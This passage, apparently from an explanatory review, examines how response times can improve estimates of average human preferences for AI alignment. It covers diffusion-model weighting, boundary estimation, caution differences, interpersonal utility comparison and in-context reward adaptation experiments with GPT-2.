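| 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.004 |

Under this weighting, a fast choice counts as strong evidence for the chosen option and a slow choice counts for almost nothing. In the example, the average weight is 2.07 for the minority and 1.08 for the majority. Multiplying each group's average weight by its mean choice gives its true drift, which is 2 for the minority and −0.5 for the majority. The average over everyone is then 0.25, which the analyst can calculate without knowing who belongs to which group.

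The estimate is noisy because it relies heavily on fast answers. In this example, with the boundary known, it takes about 310 people to bring the standard error down to half the average drift. If everyone had the same drift, the quadratic loss would require only a third to a half as many answers for the same accuracy.

Fast habitual answers are a bigger danger than fast random guesses. An answer with a response time of 0.1 counts 58 times as much as one with a response time of 1. Random guesses cancel out on average, but a few people who always quickly pick the longer response could outweigh many careful readers.

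When people compare many different pairs, the researchers treat each $z\,w(T)$ as a noisy measurement of that person's drift and run an ordinary linear regression of these values on the differences in the options' features. The coefficients approach the population's average weights as answers accumulate, provided that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the features and that the pairs people see are unrelated to their preferences. If doctors volunteered for the medical prompts, for example, the coefficients would combine the effect of the topic with doctors' tastes.

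### Estimating the shared boundary

The weights depend on the boundary, which the researchers estimate from the fastest responses. A running total rarely reaches the boundary in a very short time, and a higher boundary makes such fast responses much rarer. Drift matters less because it has had little time to move the total.

To measure how rare fast answers are, the researchers average $e^{-\lambda T}$ over all the answers, with a large value of $\lambda$. Slow answers contribute almost nothing to this average, which we can call $L(\lambda)$. For large $\lambda$, its logarithm is approximately

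$$\ln L(\lambda) \approx -a\sqrt{2\lambda} + \text{a constant that depends on the drifts}$$

Comparing two values of $\lambda$ removes the constant, which gives the estimate

$$\hat a = \frac{\ln L(\lambda) - \ln L(4\lambda)}{\sqrt{2\lambda}}$$

Under the researchers' rule, $\lambda$ increases slowly as the dataset grows and is about 28 for 10,000 answers. At that value, the formula gives 0.99 for the mixed population above, close to the true boundary of 1. Using only one value of $\lambda$ and ignoring the constant would give 0.84.

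But $L(4\lambda)$ then depends mostly on the fastest two dozen or so of the 10,000 answers, which are also the most likely to be accidents. One stray key press recorded at a decision time of 0.01 would lower the estimated boundary from 0.99 to about 0.54. An analyst therefore needs a firm lower cutoff for response times before using this method.

Non-decision time causes even more trouble. If every recorded time includes an extra $d$, the estimate rises by about $2.1\,d\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the error grows with the dataset. The paper fixes this by adding a third value, $9\lambda$, to estimate both the boundary and a constant non-decision time. It leaves non-decision times that vary between answers for future work.

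One suggestion for long texts is to add a feature to the regression for the extra difficulty of reading. This could capture a taste for longer or shorter answers, but probably not the reading delay, because a feature in the drift pushes people toward one option, while reading time delays their response whichever option they choose.

### Simulations and real choices about money

The researchers first simulated people choosing between two options, with an average drift of 0.25 and a boundary of 1.25. As the number of answers grew to a million, the error of the choice-only estimate stopped shrinking, while the error of the time-based estimate kept falling. The results were only moderately worse when the boundary had to be estimated. The pattern was the same with four features and four different distributions of preferences.

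These simulated people disagreed less than those in the 70–30 example. In one simulation, drifts were spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, so the choice-only estimate approaches 0.22 instead of the true average, 0.25. The right option could still be identified from that estimate. With only a few hundred answers, the choice-only estimate would also usually be closer to the true average than the time-based estimate, which has more sampling error.

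The researchers then reanalyzed 13,793 choices that 98 people made between money now and money later, from a dataset collected by Amasino and colleagues. They drew up to 5,000 choices at random, ignored who had made them, and estimated how much weight people put on money and on delay. They compared the direction of this pair of weights with a target direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions are identical.

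With the most answers, the time-based method reached about 0.998, while the choice-only method leveled off at 0.993 to 0.994. These scores correspond to angles of about 3.6 and 6.5 degrees from the target. Using response times therefore removed nearly half of the error left by the choice-only method, though that error was already small.

The researchers calculated the target by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the 98 results, so it wasn't a direct measure of anyone's utility. Because the target didn't use response times, the comparison isn't circular, and it suggests that response times can replace some of the information lost when answers are anonymous. But a Bradley–Terry fit measures the drift multiplied by the boundary, so the target gives more weight to cautious people. The researchers also had to shrink each person's estimates, because some people's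 choices fitted a simple rule perfectly. They dropped two other people who always chose the same way.

The reanalysis also used the recorded times without removing non-decision time. With 5,000 answers, a non-decision time of half a second would have added about 5.3 to the estimated boundary, and the weights would then be nearly proportional to one divided by the response time. The result may therefore show that giving faster answers more weight improves the estimate, rather than that the exact weights are right. The researchers say that the experiment does not establish that people follow the diffusion model.

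### When some people are more cautious

The estimator assumes that everyone has the same boundary. Suppose two people both have a drift of 1, but the first has a boundary of 1 and the second, who is more cautious, has a boundary of 2. Their ratios of mean choice to mean time are 1 and 0.5, so the second person would count for half as much as the first.

The weighting method can reduce a cautious person's contribution much more. When boundaries differ, its boundary estimate provably approaches the lowest boundary in the population. With weights calculated for a boundary of 1, the cautious person's average contribution is 0.14, because most of that person's answers come too late to count.

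This can reverse the result. Suppose half of a population has a boundary of 1 and a drift of −0.5, and the other half has a boundary of 2 and a drift of 1. The average drift is 0.25, but the weighting method gives −0.18 and so picks the wrong option. The average choice is 0.25, so the choice-only method picks the right one.

If boundaries differ only slightly, the error will be small. For larger differences, the researchers suggest estimating a separate boundary for each observed group, such as people who used the same interface or did the same type of task. This helps only if caution is similar within each group. Grouping by annotator, as ResponseRank does, would be safer, but the main advantage of the researchers' method is that it doesn't require knowing who gave each answer. Each annotator would also have to give enough answers to include some very fast ones.

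### Comparing strength between people

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* describes average drift as a utilitarian measure, one that adds up everyone's utility. This is right only if a unit of drift represents the same amount of welfare for everyone, but steadier people have more drift for the same strength of feeling.

Changing the unit changes whose preferences count more. The table compares the two people who both have a drift of 1.

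| What the unit treats as equal for everyone | Measure | Person with boundary 1 | Person with boundary 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in the evidence | Drift, $v$ | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency of choices | Bradley–Terry difference, $2av$ | 2 | 4 |
| Evidence needed to decide | Ratio, $v/a$ | 1 | 0.5 |

Suppose the cautious person favored the opposite option with a drift of 1.5. That person's option would have the higher total if we added up drifts or Bradley–Terry differences, but the other person's option would if we added up ratios. An analyst with enough repeated answers could measure all of these quantities accurately and still not know which unit to use.

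Many economists have rejected comparisons of utility between people altogether. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* quotes Kenneth Arrow's view that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". On this view, choices reveal how one person ranks options, but they can't show that Anne's gain is larger than Bob's loss. Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings alone satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions when there are at least three options.

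Amartya Sen replied that someone judging social welfare may be justified in using more information than rankings, including comparable measures of welfare. Such measures would also be useful for weighting votes. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, majority rule maximizes total utility if everyone has the same amount at stake, but when stakes differ, each vote should count in proportion to the voter's stake. In the opening example, if drift measures the stakes, the 70 people with a stake of 0.5 have a total of 35 units at stake, and the 30 people with a stake of 2 have 60.

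*Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2018) argues that choices do contain a common unit. This unit is the just-noticeable difference, the smallest improvement a person reliably detects. Psychologists usually set the threshold at a 75% chance of picking the better option. Edgeworth suggested this unit in 1881. Using it requires comparing only gains and losses, so nobody has to decide whether Anne is happier than Bob overall.

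Their main assumption is that if a change affects only one person, society should prefer it exactly when that person notices an improvement. They prove that society must then add up everyone's utilities, with each person's utility measured in just-noticeable differences. People who notice smaller differences therefore count for more. This seems right in one of their examples, where a disabled person notices every extra 100 meters between a parking spot and the door, while a healthy person might not.

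Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% chance of choosing the preferred option corresponds to a difference of about 1.1. This just-noticeable difference is the consistency unit in the table. Using it to compare people seems less right when some are simply more careful. Someone who doubles their decision boundary by thinking longer would count twice as much without caring any more about the outcome. Measuring just-noticeable differences also takes many answers from each person, which an anonymous dataset with one answer per person cannot provide.

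Money, which Whitfill and Slocum use, is another possible unit. But Argenziano and Gilboa point out that most people think giving up $100 is easier for a rich person than for a poor one. Summing dollar values would therefore give rich people's preferences more weight than many people would accept.

*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) treats the choice of unit as the central problem. It calls utilities comparable if some change, such as an extra unit of a good, always adds the same amount to everyone's utility. This change is defined without reference to anyone's preferences, so it can serve as a common yardstick. But several yardsticks may fit the same preferences and rank the options differently, in which case choosing between them takes further economic or moral argument. The paper doesn't claim that the resulting numbers measure how satisfied people feel.

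Drift has no such external standard, because the noise that defines its unit is part of each person's own decision process. Even people with the same boundary and drift could gain different amounts of welfare from getting the option they prefer.

### Adapting to new people from a few examples

An average preference is little use to someone with unusual tastes. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, by Sun, Xu and Wei, instead uses a transformer to predict a new group's choices from a few of that group's answers, without further training.

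The paper argues that average preferences cannot be estimated from choices alone when people differ, but its proof covers only a very restricted transformer. This transformer has a single layer, which multiplies each choice by the difference in the options' features, averages the products, and applies a fixed linear rule to the average. In the paper's counterexample, the options have one feature, and every difference is +1 or −1. If a person's true Bradley–Terry difference is $\theta$, the average is $\tanh(\theta/2)$, and the transformer can only multiply this average by a fixed number.

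Suppose training sets the multiplier at 3. The predicted strength is then 1.39 for a person with a strength of 1, and 3.00 for a person with a strength of 8. No single multiplier is right for both. But with unlimited choices, taking the logarithm of the odds recovers $\theta$ exactly, and a more flexible network could learn to do this. The restricted transformer still picks the right option in this example, but its probabilities are wrong.

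Response times help the restricted transformer because the ratio of mean choice to mean response time is proportional to the utility difference, so a linear rule is enough. But the method averages over several people and assumes they share one set of preferences. If they don't, the ratio gives more weight to people who decide slowly, as in the opening example.

The researchers tested the restricted transformer and GPT-2, a small language model, on familiar and unfamiliar simulated people. The familiar people came from the same two groups as those in the training data, and the unfamiliar people came from a third.

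| Model | Familiar, choices only | Familiar, with times | Unfamiliar, choices only | Unfamiliar, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted transformer | 93.6% | 87.8% | 78.3% | 89.1% |
| GPT-2 | 92.5% | 90.5% | 69.4% | 87.5% |

Response times greatly improved accuracy on unfamiliar people but reduced it somewhat on familiar ones. This is probably because the choice-only models learned what the familiar groups tend to like, which improved their accuracy on those groups but hurt it on the new one. GPT-2's poor result on unfamiliar people doesn't follow from the impossibility proof, because GPT-2 isn't limited to a linear rule. It may not have been trained on enough kinds of people to learn a general method.

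The real test used Smith and Krajbich's food gambles, with a few of the 42 participants held out as the unfamiliar group. The table shows GPT-2's accuracy.

| Examples shown | Familiar, choices only | Familiar, with times | Unfamiliar, choices only | Unfamiliar, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 60.6% | 63.3% | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 67.9% | 68.1% | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 71.0% | 63.1% | 70.5% |

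With 16 examples, response times cut the gap between familiar and unfamiliar people from 4.4 points to 0.5. They also helped a little with familiar people, unlike in the simulations. The different training losses mentioned earlier may explain some of the gain. The shuffling test that Kaufmann and colleagues used for ResponseRank would help separate the effect of response times from that of the losses.

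The transformer also had some information about the unfamiliar participants, because it received each person's own ratings of the foods in every gamble. It didn't have to infer which foods they liked, only how they turned those ratings into choices, which probably varies less between people than taste in food does.
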